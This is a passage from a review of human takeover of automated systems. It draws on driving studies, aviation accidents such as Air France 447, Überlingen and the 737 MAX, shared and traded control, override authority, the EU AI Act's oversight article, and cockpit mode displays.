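According to two studies that Liang and colleagues cite, drivers put their hands back on the wheel in about the same time in different situations, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. The time until they deliberately steer or brake varies much more, but it shows only when control began. Researchers don't agree on how to judge what follows. Liang and colleagues counted 38 indicators of takeover outcomes, some of which conflict. For example, a driver who brakes abruptly scores well on staying far from a collision, but the braking is uncomfortable and might surprise the driver behind.

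A person's control can remain worse for some time after their first action. *Who's the Boss?* (Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2020) cites a study in which drivers who had just resumed control after an automation failure performed worse for the first 20 seconds than drivers who were steering by hand when a gust of wind hit. In another study it cites, drivers steered less erratically in the first 20 seconds if they could choose when to take over.

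Their own experiment gave 11 people about four seconds to avoid each obstacle on a simulated road. The automation failed to detect two of every ten obstacles, and nothing warned the driver when this happened. They tested three ways of combining driver and automation, and teams coped worst with these failures when the driver had to press a button to take over. The driver had to see the obstacle, realize that the car was not going to avoid it, press the button and steer within those four seconds.

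*When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 licensed drivers in a simulator that drove itself until a spoken message told them to take control. It measured the time from a driver's first use of a pedal or the steering wheel until the driver had stopped, changed lanes or passed the hazard. This took about 15 seconds when a pedestrian walked into the road and about 8.6 seconds when a crashed car blocked the left lane. The pedestrian was moving, so part of the difference may come from the event rather than from how well the drivers handled it.

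Holding a conversation or doing a memory task beforehand did not significantly change that time. This is weak evidence that distraction is harmless, because timing began only after the driver had noticed the problem and started to respond, and distraction probably causes most of its delay before then. The result was also imprecise. For the memory task, the 95% confidence interval ran from 2.4 seconds faster to 2.5 seconds slower.

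### Out of the loop

Bainbridge described how people who supervise a machine lose current knowledge of the process it controls, which researchers now call the out-of-the-loop problem. Supervisors may not notice a change because they are looking elsewhere, and may not understand it because they have not felt how the process responds to each correction.

*The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (Cai, Demir and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 eye-tracking study by Pipkorn and colleagues in which drivers directed 75.4% of their gaze at the road when driving by hand and 41.2% when the car drove itself. After a takeover request, the share of gaze on the instruments rose to 40% before falling again, as drivers spent some of the first seconds finding out what they had to do.

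Cai and colleagues tested 34 drivers in a simulator and gave them no task besides driving. During automated driving, the drivers still looked for long periods at a tablet in the car. They may have been monitoring the automation, since the tablet showed the speed limit, upcoming events and how well the car could detect its surroundings, but drivers who monitor the automation closely can still lose track of the traffic.

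### The first minute of Air France 447

On the night of June 1, 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic. The captain was resting and two copilots were at the controls. Ice crystals obstructed the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft hit the ocean less than four and a half minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. The table is based on the final report of the BEA, the French air accident investigation agency.

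| Seconds after the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Alarm sounds, and the pilot flying says "I have the controls" |
| 5 | Stall warning sounds briefly after the pilot pulls the nose up |
| 11 | The other copilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 13 to 20 | The other copilot reads out system messages in a disorganized way |
| 31 | Left speed display recovers and shows 223 knots, about 50 below the starting speed |
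| 45 | The other copilot begins calling the captain |
| 46 | Stall warning starts again and sounds for 54 seconds |
| 55 | Aircraft is above the height its engines can sustain and still climbing |
| 97 | Captain returns to the cockpit |

This was a fast takeover by the measure used in the driving studies. The alarm was impossible to miss, and the pilot was moving the stick within about five seconds. BEA calls taking manual control at that point the normal, learned reaction. After about ten seconds, the crew noticed that something was wrong with the speed readings, but they never connected this with the procedure for unreliable airspeed or recognized the stall that followed.

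Startle is a brief, involuntary reaction to a sudden event. Surprise is a reaction to something unexpected, and it can last until the person makes sense of what happened. BEA attributes the pilot's abrupt first inputs to startle and emotional shock, made worse by a lack of practice in flying by hand at high altitude. It doesn't think this explains why he kept the nose up, and it considers other explanations, including concentration on the aircraft's rolling, an earlier wish to climb above the clouds, and mental overload. Startle therefore probably explains the first few seconds better than the rest of the minute.

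The aircraft had also changed mode. In the A330's normal control law, the flight computers keep the pilot from raising the nose far enough to stall. When the speed readings became inconsistent, the computers switched to "alternate law", which lacks that protection. The other copilot read the change aloud, but BEA thinks the pilot flying may not have fully grasped it and may have believed that the aircraft could not stall. When the guidance bars reappeared on the display, they were in vertical speed mode, and by the time of the second stall warning they were directing a climb of 1,400 feet per minute. Nobody called out that mode, and BEA thinks the pilot flying probably tried to follow the bars. BEA inferred both points about him from the recordings, since no pilot survived.

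The time to recover ran out gradually. BEA found that the aircraft left its flight envelope (the range of speeds and heights at which it can fly safely) within the first minute, and that each passing second required a more forceful correction. By 55 seconds, only pushing the nose down to descend could have brought it back. After about two minutes, perhaps only an exceptionally determined crew with a good understanding of the situation could have recovered.

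The takeover itself caused much of this urgency. The autopilot had left the aircraft near its normal cruising attitude, and one display showed the correct speed again after about half a minute. If the pilot had held that attitude, the crew would probably have had much longer to find the right procedure. A quick first action can reduce the time available if the person acts before understanding the situation, but it would count as a success in an experiment that measures only speed.

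### What carries over to experts

Most participants in the driving experiments were ordinary drivers. Azimi and colleagues, for example, recruited theirs through university mailing lists, flyers and word of mouth. The stages and the time-budget condition also apply to pilots and clinicians, but there is little reason to expect them to take back control in the same number of seconds.

Practiced people may respond faster. Liang and colleagues calculate an average response time of 1.14 seconds from takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, compared with 2.72 seconds in mostly simulated driving. They treat this as a difference between real cars and simulators, but the manufacturers' drivers were presumably trained test drivers who were watching the road, so skill and attention could also explain the gap.

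Pilots took far longer in accident recordings and simulators. The NASA crew whose autothrottle silently disconnected took 49 seconds to acknowledge it, and the Asiana crew tried to abort the landing about 27 seconds after their speed reached its target. These are individual cases, two of them disasters, and can't give an average for pilots, but they show that time can be lost in noticing a problem or in understanding it. The NASA and Asiana crews were slow to notice the problem, while the Air France crew noticed at once but didn't understand it. Driving experiments usually make both noticing and understanding easy, because a voice or chime announces the takeover and the obstacle is visible ahead.

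The remote operators of autonomous ships are also trained, and Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) conclude in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* that the operators' unsafe actions are concentrated in handovers and emergencies. This supports the view that expertise doesn't make handovers safe, but it doesn't show how long operators need to take back control.

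To understand the problem, an anesthesiologist may have to check whether a low BIS comes from the drug or a loose electrode, and acting on it may include crossing the room and finding the right control. A designer who used the drivers' 2.72 seconds would not allow time for most of this work. A useful test would measure the time from the first sign of a fault until the patient is stable, with clinicians facing their usual distractions and not knowing when the fault will occur. If even well-prepared people can't meet the deadline, the designer has to assign the first response to someone or something else.

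### Changing hands without a jump

A handover can disturb the process even when the person makes no mistakes, because a controller retains information from the past. A PID controller, for example, stores the accumulated error, and that value can drift away from what the patient needs while a person controls the pump.

Suppose a controller is infusing propofol at 6 mg/kg/h, with BIS steady at its target of 50. The entire rate comes from the accumulated-error term. The patient's blood pressure falls, so the anesthesiologist switches to manual control and lowers the rate to 4. BIS settles at 55. If the controller keeps calculating in the background, it keeps adding up an error it cannot correct. If the accumulated-error term grows from 6 to 8 in ten minutes and the present error of 5 contributes another 0.5, the controller will immediately raise the rate to 8.5 when the anesthesiologist switches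 back, more than double the manual rate. Freezing the accumulated-error term during manual control would reduce the jump, but the new rate would still be 6.5.

Bumpless transfer prevents this by matching the controller's output to the actual rate before the switch. With *I* for the stored term and BIS steady, the controller sets

$$I = u_{manual} - K_P\,e = 4 - 0.5 = 3.5$$

Its first automatic output is then 3.5 + 0.5 = 4, the rate the patient was already receiving. If BIS stays above target, the rate rises gradually from there. MathWorks, which makes engineering software, calls this a "tracking" mode, in which the controller continually adjusts its stored term so that its output follows the manual signal. *PID Control with Bumpless Transfer* describes the controller as in effect always on, even while a person sets the output.

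An outdated error value can also cause a jump. *Integral Windup and Bumpless Transfer* simulates a heater that runs at 25% power under manual control before a controller takes over. The basic controller's stored previous error is still zero, so it treats the whole present error as a sudden change. With the simulation's constants, it would raise the power from 25% to 75% in one step if the temperature were 4 degrees below target. The improved version bases its proportional response on changes in the measured temperature, keeps the power unchanged on the first step, and then corrects gradually.

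The term also applies when a person takes over. In a column for ISA, the International Society of Automation, the engineer Brian Hrankowsky reports that in his plants the term nearly always means that the output stays the same when control switches from automatic to manual. This avoids a jolt, but the person has to start from whatever output the machine last set. On Air France 447, the autothrust had just reduced power to slow the aircraft slightly. When it disconnected, the engines stayed at 84% of their rated fan speed, although level flight needed about 95%, and the crew did not readjust the thrust for 13 seconds.

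A matched output can still be wrong for the patient or the aircraft. Matching also removes a physical cue that control has transferred, so the person relies more on a display or an alarm to notice the change.

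## Who should have control authority when decisions take seconds

If a designer has a machine respond first because people would be too slow, the designer still has to decide whether a person may overrule it. Pilots' organizations, engineers and regulators disagree about this. The evidence below concerns controllers that follow fixed rules, not learned models.

### Four ways to divide authority

The main arrangements differ most in the last few seconds before harm.

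| Arrangement | In the last seconds | If the person does nothing | If the machine is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human command with machine advice | Machine recommends an action and the person carries it out | Nobody acts | Person can ignore the advice |
| Machine control with human veto | Machine acts unless the person stops it | Machine acts | Person has to notice and stop it in time |
| Continuous blending | Both commands affect the output | Machine acts, perhaps too weakly | Person has to work against it |
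| Machine intervention only at a limit | Person is in control until the machine steps in | Machine acts | Machine may disrupt a safe maneuver |

Three of these arrangements already exist in anesthesia. Software that recommends a dose gives advice. A closed-loop propofol pump controls the drug, but the anesthesiologist can veto it. Hureau's remifentanil controller also has a limit, a cutoff for low blood pressure or heart rate.

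A driver's veto is of little use if the machine acts very late. Some automatic emergency brakes engage only when a collision is less than about 0.8 seconds away, according to de Winter and colleagues. Few drivers could recognize a mistake and cancel the braking in that time. A machine that acts earlier leaves more time for a veto, but it will also intervene more often when the driver was about to brake anyway.

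### When two commands cancel out

The simplest rule for blending is

$$u = a\,h + (1-a)\,m$$

where *h* is the human's command, *m* is the machine's command, and *a* is the human's share of authority, between 0 and 1. If *a* = 0.5, the driver steers 10 degrees to the right and the machine steers 8 degrees to the right, the car steers 9 degrees to the right. Averaging works well here because the two nearly agree.

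Now suppose that an obstacle is straight ahead, with room to pass on either side. The driver steers 10 degrees to the right (+10) and the machine 10 degrees to the left (−10):

$$u = 0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times (-10) = 0$$

The car drives straight into the obstacle, although either swerve alone would have avoided it. An uneven split may not help. For these two commands, *u* = 20*a* − 10, so if the car has to steer at least 6 degrees in either direction to miss the obstacle, one party needs at least 80% of the authority (*a* ≥ 0.8 or *a* ≤ 0.2).

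Some designs vary the machine's authority during operation, for example according to the operator's workload. *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (Uzun and Yildiz, 2026) identifies a weakness in this approach. Faulty assistance changes the vehicle's path, which changes the operator's workload. Because the software uses that workload to decide how much assistance to allow, the fault can also shift the limits on assistance.

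Their design adds the two commands instead of averaging them, and restricts the machine's part with barrier functions. A barrier function *b* measures the remaining safety margin. It is positive in the safe region and zero at the boundary, and the software enforces

$$\frac{db}{dt} + \gamma\,b \ge 0$$

With γ = 5 per second, a margin of 0.1 may shrink by at most 0.5 per second, and a margin of 0.01 by at most 0.05 per second. Because this limit falls in proportion to the margin, the margin can't drop below zero. At each moment, the software applies the permitted assistance closest to the automation's original command. Zero assistance is always permitted, so the software can always leave the pilot in sole control.

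The software keeps the limits from drifting by also simulating the pilot flying without assistance and deriving the limits from that simulation, which a fault in the real assistance can't affect. Uzun and Yildiz tested this on a simulated F-16 that had to follow a changing pitch angle. The table compares the tracking error with the pilot's error when flying alone.

| Assistance | Without the barriers | With the barriers |
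|---|---|---|
| Working normally | 30% lower | 13% lower |
| Drifting steadily | 14% higher | 1% higher |
| Frozen at one value | 8% higher | About the same |
| Reversed | 62% higher | 11% higher |
| Amplified 35 times | 77% higher | 13% lower |

The barriers removed most of the harm caused by the faults, but also more than half the benefit of working assistance. The pilot was simulated with a simple equation, so the test doesn't show how a person would react as the assistance faded in and out.

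"Safe" in this design also means staying close to what the pilot would have done alone. In the obstacle example, such a filter could remove the machine's opposing swerve and leave the driver's. But if the driver hadn't seen the obstacle, it could also remove the machine's swerve that would have saved the car. The method protects a competent operator from a bad machine, but it doesn't address operator error.

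### The debate over haptic shared control

De Winter and colleagues debate in a joint article whether cars should use haptic shared control, in which the driver feels the automation's guidance as a force on the steering wheel or pedal. Abbink supports it, De Winter prefers traded control, and Petermeijer tries to reconcile the two positions.

Abbink's central premise is that drivers who keep steering stay ready to correct the automation. He thinks traded control suits aviation better than driving because drivers, unlike pilots, are not professionals and have much less time to respond. His most striking evidence is a 2008 simulator study by Flemisch and colleagues, in which a sensor failed silently just before a curve. Drivers with haptic shared control stayed in their lane, while all those supervising the automation left the road.

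De Winter answers that the study places a complete sensor failure at nearly the worst possible moment, and that such failures are rare. That is a fair objection to using the study to estimate how many crashes shared control would prevent, but it doesn't undermine the finding about what happens after a failure. Petermeijer worries that drivers may stop paying attention even with their hands on the wheel, and there is little evidence on whether long use of shared control has this effect.

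A second premise is that haptic guidance improves ordinary driving, but the gains are small. In one simulator study, drivers on a narrow road averaged 7.4 cm from the lane center with guidance and 8.7 cm without. They also drove faster with guidance, at 113 km/h instead of 106, which could cancel out the safety benefit. Abbink's case doesn't depend on such gains, because he regards catching the automation's errors as the main purpose.

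Abbink also argues that drivers can feel what the automation is doing, which should improve their mode awareness. De Winter points out that when the driver and the automation agree, the forces may be too weak to feel. The driver then can't tell by touch whether the system is on, so haptic control may cause the confusion it is supposed to prevent. The forces are easy to feel mostly when the two disagree, for example about whether to change lanes, and drivers may then find them annoying enough to switch the system off.

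De Winter's strongest argument is about emergencies. In a simulator study by Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues, the automation steered around a pedestrian, did nothing, or steered into oncoming traffic. Under traded control, the steering wheel was disconnected, so the driver could not interfere. De Winter used the results to estimate how many collisions would occur in 1,000 emergencies if the automation steered correctly in 990 and into traffic in the other 10.

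| Arrangement | Expected collisions per 1,000 emergencies |
|---|---|
| Automation alone | 10 |
| Haptic control with strong guidance | 55 |
| Haptic control with weak guidance | 228 |

The automation avoided every collision when it worked and caused one whenever it failed. With haptic control, drivers sometimes collided even when the guidance was correct, because avoiding a collision still depended on their cooperation. De Winter adds that automation alone would do better than haptic control even if it failed in 25% of emergencies. For strong guidance, this can be true only if drivers collided in at least 86% of the cases in which it steered them into traffic. Strong guidance would then also have given drivers little protection from a faulty system.

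The estimate covers only real emergencies. A system with full authority could also swerve when there is no pedestrian. The harm from that depends on how often it happens, and the estimate doesn't include that frequency.

Abbink wants to exclude emergency braking and steering from the debate because they act only when a driver no longer could. De Winter accuses him of using a definition to exclude the counterexamples. Abbink is right that a last-moment intervention differs from automation that drives for an hour under supervision, but it can also prevent crashes that haptic guidance does not, as de Winter argues. A car could use haptic guidance in ordinary driving and automatic steering in an emergency. De Winter and colleagues mention this combination but say it needs more research on how to resolve conflicts between the driver's actions and the automation's.

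Petermeijer proposes basing the choice on how complex the surroundings are. On a highway, the automation can usually recognize its limits early and give the driver plenty of time to take over, which favors traded control. In a city, the available time is unpredictable, so the driver's hands should stay on or near the wheel. The proposal is sensible, but his graph of how performance changes with complexity is hypothetical. He also expects traded control to suit more conditions as automation improves, so a rule based on cars from 2022 will become outdated.

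### A direct comparison on the road

De Winter and colleagues complained that few studies had tested sharing and trading control side by side. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) did so with 24 drivers in a simulator. Meaningful human control is the principle that an automated system should respond to the reasons of the people concerned, and that at least one person should be responsible for what it does.

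The car drove at a fixed 50 km/h while the drivers steered it past slower traffic. Once in every automated run, the automation steered toward a motorcyclist without warning, so the driver had to intervene. In the shared version, the driver and the automation could both turn the wheel at all times. In the traded version, the automation stopped steering as soon as the driver applied more than a slight force, and began to take over again once the driver had relaxed for a second.

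Drivers responded 1.33 standard deviations sooner under shared control and used less force. Their safety margin, measured as the minimum time to collision with the motorcyclist, also increased, but by only 0.35 standard deviations.

George and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. The drivers were 23 to 36 years old, came from a university community, and had been told to expect failures. The traded-control version had no takeover warnings, which a commercial car would normally have. Some of the difference in response time may also come from how the researchers detected a response. Under shared control, they recorded it when the driver and the automation began to oppose each other, but under traded control, they recorded it when the driver gained authority.

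Drivers' ratings did not reliably reflect how much control they had. Those who responded later tended to report more control, perhaps because late corrections have to be larger and so are more noticeable. Drivers also felt that the car understood them better when there was less conflict at the wheel, although the automation was only following a recorded path.

### When either party can take control

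In most traded control, the person decides when to switch modes. *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2021) tested software that could also do so. A robot either followed the operator's joystick or drove itself to a chosen destination. The software switched modes when the robot's progress fell too far short of what a good planner would achieve. An alarm, a synthetic voice and an on-screen message announced each change.

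Sixteen operators in a simulation finished the driving task in an average of 374 seconds when either they or the software could switch control, and 418 seconds when only they could. The software made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches in an average run. The same people had done the operator-only runs seven months earlier, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

The advantage disappeared with a real robot in an office building. Twelve operators had to find stuffed animals representing victims and signs marking hazards. They took 350 seconds on average when either they or the software could switch who was in control, and 328 seconds when only they could, a difference that was not statistically significant. Sometimes an operator drove closer to a sign to read it. The software treated the detour as poor progress and took control, and the operator took it back. Control switched 15 times per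 run when either could switch it, compared with 9 when only the operator could.

Chiou and colleagues call this a conflict for control. It was probably not mode confusion, since the software announced every change. The operator wanted to read a sign, the software was optimizing progress toward a destination, and the only way to settle the difference was to switch again. A few lost seconds did little harm to a slow robot but could use up all the available time in a car or an aircraft.

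### Überlingen: two instructions and 36 seconds

On the night of July 1, 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 freighter were converging at 36,000 feet near the German town of Überlingen. Both had TCAS, a collision-avoidance system. When two aircraft with TCAS get too close, their systems coordinate by radio and advise one crew to climb and the other to descend. The crews fly the maneuvers themselves, so humans are in command and the machine advises.

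The air traffic controller, who was handling two workstations alone, noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, TCAS issued advisories for the Tupolev to climb and the 757 to descend. The 757's crew followed TCAS and the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. They collided 36 seconds after the advisories, killing all 71 people on board.

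The controller didn't know what TCAS had advised, and the German investigators found that the rules on which instruction to follow were incomplete and partly contradictory. A near-collision over Japan 17 months earlier had happened in a similar way. In 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization made it explicit that pilots are to follow the TCAS advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

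Pilots still fly the maneuver under this rule, but they have little discretion over its direction because the two aircraft's maneuvers must be coordinated. Either aircraft could have climbed as long as the other descended, so the advice protects both only if both crews follow it. A pilot who overrules it also changes the risk for people in the other aircraft, whose crew has no time to find out about the decision.

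### The 737 MAX: a veto that had to be repeated

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had a program called MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. On both flights, the sensor was wrong. Each aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

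MCAS was a machine intervention at a limit, and the pilots could formally overrule it. They could move the stabilizer back with a switch on the control column, but MCAS could activate again five seconds after they released it. The crew of Lion Air 610, the first flight to crash, countered MCAS more than 20 times before losing control. Two other switches disconnected the stabilizer's motor. The Lion Air crew did not use them, and Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines 302, the second flight to crash, used them but could not turn the stabilizer back by hand at high speed.

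The day before the first crash, a different crew in the same aircraft used the veto successfully, disconnecting the motor and landing safely. But a veto is much weaker than it appears in a table of functions if it works only when a crew identifies the right procedure early enough amid several alarms. Uzun and Yildiz attribute the failures to a fixed assignment of authority combined with faulty sensor data, which led to repeated unwanted interventions.

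Boeing's redesigned software compares both sensors and acts only once each time they indicate that the nose is too high. It also can't move the stabilizer further than the pilots can counter by pulling on the column. The software still moves the stabilizer automatically, but these changes limit the harm a mistake can do.

### Fighter jets that pull up by themselves

The US Air Force began equipping F-16s with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system in 2014. The system continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it recovered immediately and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. When that path would barely clear the terrain, the system rolls the wings level, pulls the nose up, and then returns control to the pilot.

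The fighter jet's automatic ground-collision avoidance system was designed around three rules, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Not impeding the pilot ranks above avoiding collisions because fighter pilots fly low and dive steeply on purpose. A system that often interrupted them would be dangerous in combat, and pilots would probably switch it off. The system therefore waits until a pilot who was aware of the ground would already have pulled up. The pilot can also override it.

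Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-16, credits the system with saving more than ten pilots. In one 2016 case, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the aircraft went into a steep dive. An instructor in another jet radioed the student to recover, and the system pulled the aircraft up. An unconscious pilot could not have acted on advice, so there is little doubt that the system prevented a crash. In other cases, it is harder to know whether the pilot would have recovered unaided.

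MCAS and the fighter's system both intervene at a limit, but an intervention that ends within seconds is easier to get right than one that can continue indefinitely. The fighter's system makes one short maneuver and then returns control to the pilot, whereas MCAS could repeat its command for as long as the false reading lasted.

### The King Air whose pilots were awake

Garmin's Emergency Autoland takes over a small aircraft, chooses an airport, lands, brakes and shuts down the engines. More than 2,500 aircraft had it by October 2026 (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*), but only one use had been recorded outside tests and demonstrations.

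On December 20, 2025, a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The pilots put on oxygen masks. The aircraft's emergency system engaged automatically, as designed, and flew the aircraft to an airport near Denver. On the way, a synthetic voice announced "pilot incapacitation" on the radio.

Neither pilot was incapacitated. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* quotes the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, as saying the pilots chose to leave the system on because of clouds, ice, mountains and the unexplained loss of pressure. They were ready to take over if it malfunctioned. The operator also cited the system's "all-or-nothing" design, which did not let the pilots keep the automatic flying and take back only some of the other tasks.

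One of those tasks was communication. The Air Current reports that a nearby pilot recorded one of the King Air's crew saying they could talk only on the emergency frequency. The control tower treated the aircraft as having no working radio and cleared it to land on any runway. The pilots could take back control of the whole flight, but they couldn't correct the false message about themselves without canceling the landing.

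Garmin designed Autoland for a passenger whose pilot is unconscious. That passenger would almost certainly die without help, so even a less reliable autopilot is a great improvement. This reasoning let Garmin certify Autoland to a lower standard of reliability than the automatic landing systems on airliners. It doesn't apply when two capable pilots are on board and could land by hand. Autoland also can't abort a landing and try again, and The Air Current says the flight manual supplement doesn't explain this limitation.

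The manual limits Autoland to emergencies caused by incapacitation, but US rules let a captain deviate from any rule as far as an emergency requires. The safe landing doesn't show whether the decision was right, since the pilots might have landed just as safely by hand. The Air Current argues that if the landing had gone wrong, the pilots would almost certainly have taken the blame, whether or not they had the information to supervise the system. Ryan reports in *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* that the FAA was investigating the event.

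### Should a person always be able to override?

The International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) argues that pilots should be able to take full control whenever they want to, without "exceptional skill, alertness, or strength". Its 2025 paper, *Crew Awareness of and Authority over Systems Affecting Flight Path and Energy*, applies this to every system that can move an aircraft's control surfaces or change its thrust. The paper also calls for pilots to know the status of these systems at all times and to be able to immediately undo any change a system makes to its own configuration.

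The 737 MAX is the best argument for this position. Its pilots could override the automation, but doing so required skill, alertness and, on the second accident flight, physical strength. The federation has extended the principle to AI. In a joint paper reported by African Pilot (2026), it and the European Cockpit Association (ECA) accept AI only as a support tool and insist that humans make the final decisions. ECA's own paper, *Safeguarding Pilot Authority*, bases this on pilots' judgment, ethics and adaptability, which it says automation can't replicate.

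The opposing argument is that people also override machines that are right. De Winter cites the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who noted that the operators of nuclear plants and high-speed trains are kept out of the control loop in some critical situations because human input can be slow and unreliable. The Tupolev's crew acted against a correct advisory, and in the study by Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues, drivers who kept some control hit pedestrians whom the automation alone would have avoided.

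A simple calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Let *p* be the chance that the machine is wrong in an emergency, *c* the chance that the person then corrects it in time, and *w* the chance that the person wrongly overrides a machine that is right. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, an override prevents more accidents than it causes only if

$$p\,c > (1-p)\,w$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that people correct half of the machine's errors and wrongly override 2% of its correct actions. If the machine is wrong in 1% of emergencies, human overrides prevent 50 accidents and cause 198 in 10,000 emergencies. If the machine is wrong in 10%, overrides prevent 500 and cause 180.

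Less time lowers *c* and probably raises *w*, so the case for an override weakens as the deadline gets shorter. Making the override easier, as IFALPA wants, helps people correct the machine's errors but also makes it easier to interrupt a correct action. We can't estimate these rates from four well-known cases.

Designers also have to estimate *p* before the machine enters service, and they may be badly wrong. In its safety analysis, Boeing did not anticipate how MCAS would behave with a failed sensor amid the alarms of a real flight. An override protects against this kind of mistake, which is a good reason to keep one even where the estimates slightly favor leaving it out. This reason is weaker for a brief, well-tested maneuver in the last second, when hardly anyone could use the override correctly. The fighter jets' system has an override anyway, and it has still saved pilots who were unable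 to act.

### What European law asks for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice anomalies, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure, and remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output.

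The article doesn't specify how quickly an override has to work or who should prevail in the last seconds. The safety of a stop button also depends on the state it puts the system in. A car can often pull over, but a ventilator would need a fallback mode that keeps the patient alive until someone takes over.

The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, set August 2, 2026 as the date its rules would start to apply to high-risk systems on a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and critical infrastructure. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the date was August 2, 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

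Few of the machines described here would fall under Article 14. The Act leaves aircraft and cars mainly to their own safety laws, which are to take its requirements into account later. Its definition of AI also excludes software that only follows rules written entirely by people, so it probably doesn't cover a simple PID controller for propofol. A learned model that set the propofol dose itself would much more clearly fall under Article 14, and its manufacturer would have to show that an anesthesiologist could understand it well enough to know when to stop it.

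## Displays and alerts that show who is in control

An anesthesiologist with a stop button still needs to know when to press it, so the display has to show who controls each function, the machine's current goal, what it will do next, how close it is to its limits, and when it will hand over control. Nearly all the displays researchers have tested for this purpose belong to autopilots that follow fixed rules, though one recent study, on a boat, used a learned model.

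### Why a mode name conveys so little

The word HOLD gave the Asiana crew almost none of this information. *Augmented Visualization Cues on Primary Flight Display Facilitating Pilot's Monitoring Performance* (Li, Horn and colleagues, 2020) lists five steps that a Boeing 777 pilot must take to find out what is controlling the airspeed. The pilot reads the autothrottle label and works out whether that mode controls speed. If it doesn't, the pilot reads the pitch label, works out whether the autopilot is holding the speed by raising or lowering the nose, and checks that the autopilot is on.

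One label can also stand for several behaviors. *Aiding Vertical Guidance Understanding* (Feary, McCrobie and colleagues, 1998) gives an example from the MD-11 airliner, whose software used 289 rules to choose vertical targets and control modes. The table compares the standard annunciator with the paper's redesign in two kinds of descent.

| What the aircraft is doing | Standard label | Redesigned label |
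|---|---|---|
| It started down late and is descending fast to get back to its planned path | 355 PITCH, IDLE | 355, LATE DESCENT |
| The planned path is too steep, so it is holding its speed until the path flattens | 340 PITCH, IDLE | 340, DESCENT OVERSPEED |

On the standard display, the two situations differ only in target speed. A pilot who recognizes the first knows that the aircraft may miss an altitude restriction ahead. In the second, the software has changed its behavior by itself to keep the speed from rising too far.

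Pilots don't reliably work out the mode from the aircraft's movement either. In a simulator experiment reported in *Experimental Study of Vertical Flight Path Mode Awareness* (Johnson and Pritchett, 1995), airline pilots flew approaches by commanding a flight path angle. During one approach, an experimenter engaged vertical speed mode instead, and the aircraft descended too fast. Ten of the 12 pilots didn't notice the high descent rate until the aircraft was well off its path.

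### Tests of redesigned annunciators

Feary and colleagues tested their labels with 27 MD-11 pilots in three groups. The first group used the standard display, the second used it after a computer lesson on the vertical modes, and the third took the lesson and used the new display. The experimenters stopped a simulated flight from Portland to Seattle at eight points and asked the pilots what the aircraft was doing, what it would do next and what the annunciator would then show. The pilots who took the lesson did better than those who didn't, and those who also had the new display did better still.

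This is fairly good evidence that a label describing behavior is easier to understand. But the groups differed in flying experience despite random assignment, and the screens stayed on during the questions, so pilots with the new labels could read part of the answer. The labels are meant to be used that way, but the test doesn't show whether a busy pilot would look at them without being asked.

Li, Horn and colleagues kept the labels and added a green border around the speed, altitude or heading whenever the automation was controlling it. Their 20 participants, who had between 40 and 11,000 flight hours, watched a recorded approach to Gatwick with and without the borders. They called out every change they noticed in mode, speed or altitude.

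| Average per participant | Standard display | Green borders |
|---|---|---|
| Mode changes called out | 3.5 | 4.8 |
| Length of each fixation | 0.46 seconds | 0.39 seconds |
| Mental demand, out of 100 | 58 | 51 |

Participants caught about 80% of the recording's six label changes when the borders were shown and 58% when they weren't. (The published p-value, 0.023, doesn't fit the test statistic, which implies a much smaller one.) The participants knew they had to look for changes, and they only had to notice them, not explain them. Nobody was flying, and the researchers did not measure reaction time. They interpret the shorter fixations as faster understanding, which is plausible, but people can also look at something briefly because they are being careless.

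Another option is to move the annunciator to the panel where pilots select modes, so that they see the result next to the button they have just pressed. *The evaluation of pilot's situational awareness during mode changes on flight mode* (Li, White and colleagues, 2016) tested this in a Boeing 747 simulator with 19 pilots and aerospace engineers. Participants' fixations were shorter and their pupils smaller, which the researchers take as signs of less effort. They reported only gaze and pupil measures, which don't show whether participants noticed more mode changes.

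### Showing what will happen next

Pilots need warning of the next mode as well as a label for the current one. *Development and Evaluation of a Prototype Electronic Vertical Situation Display* (Vakil, 1996) describes a prototype that showed the flight from the side, with the aircraft's predicted path and the point where the autopilot would change modes. Eight airline pilots used it in a simulator with seven scenarios based on known problems.

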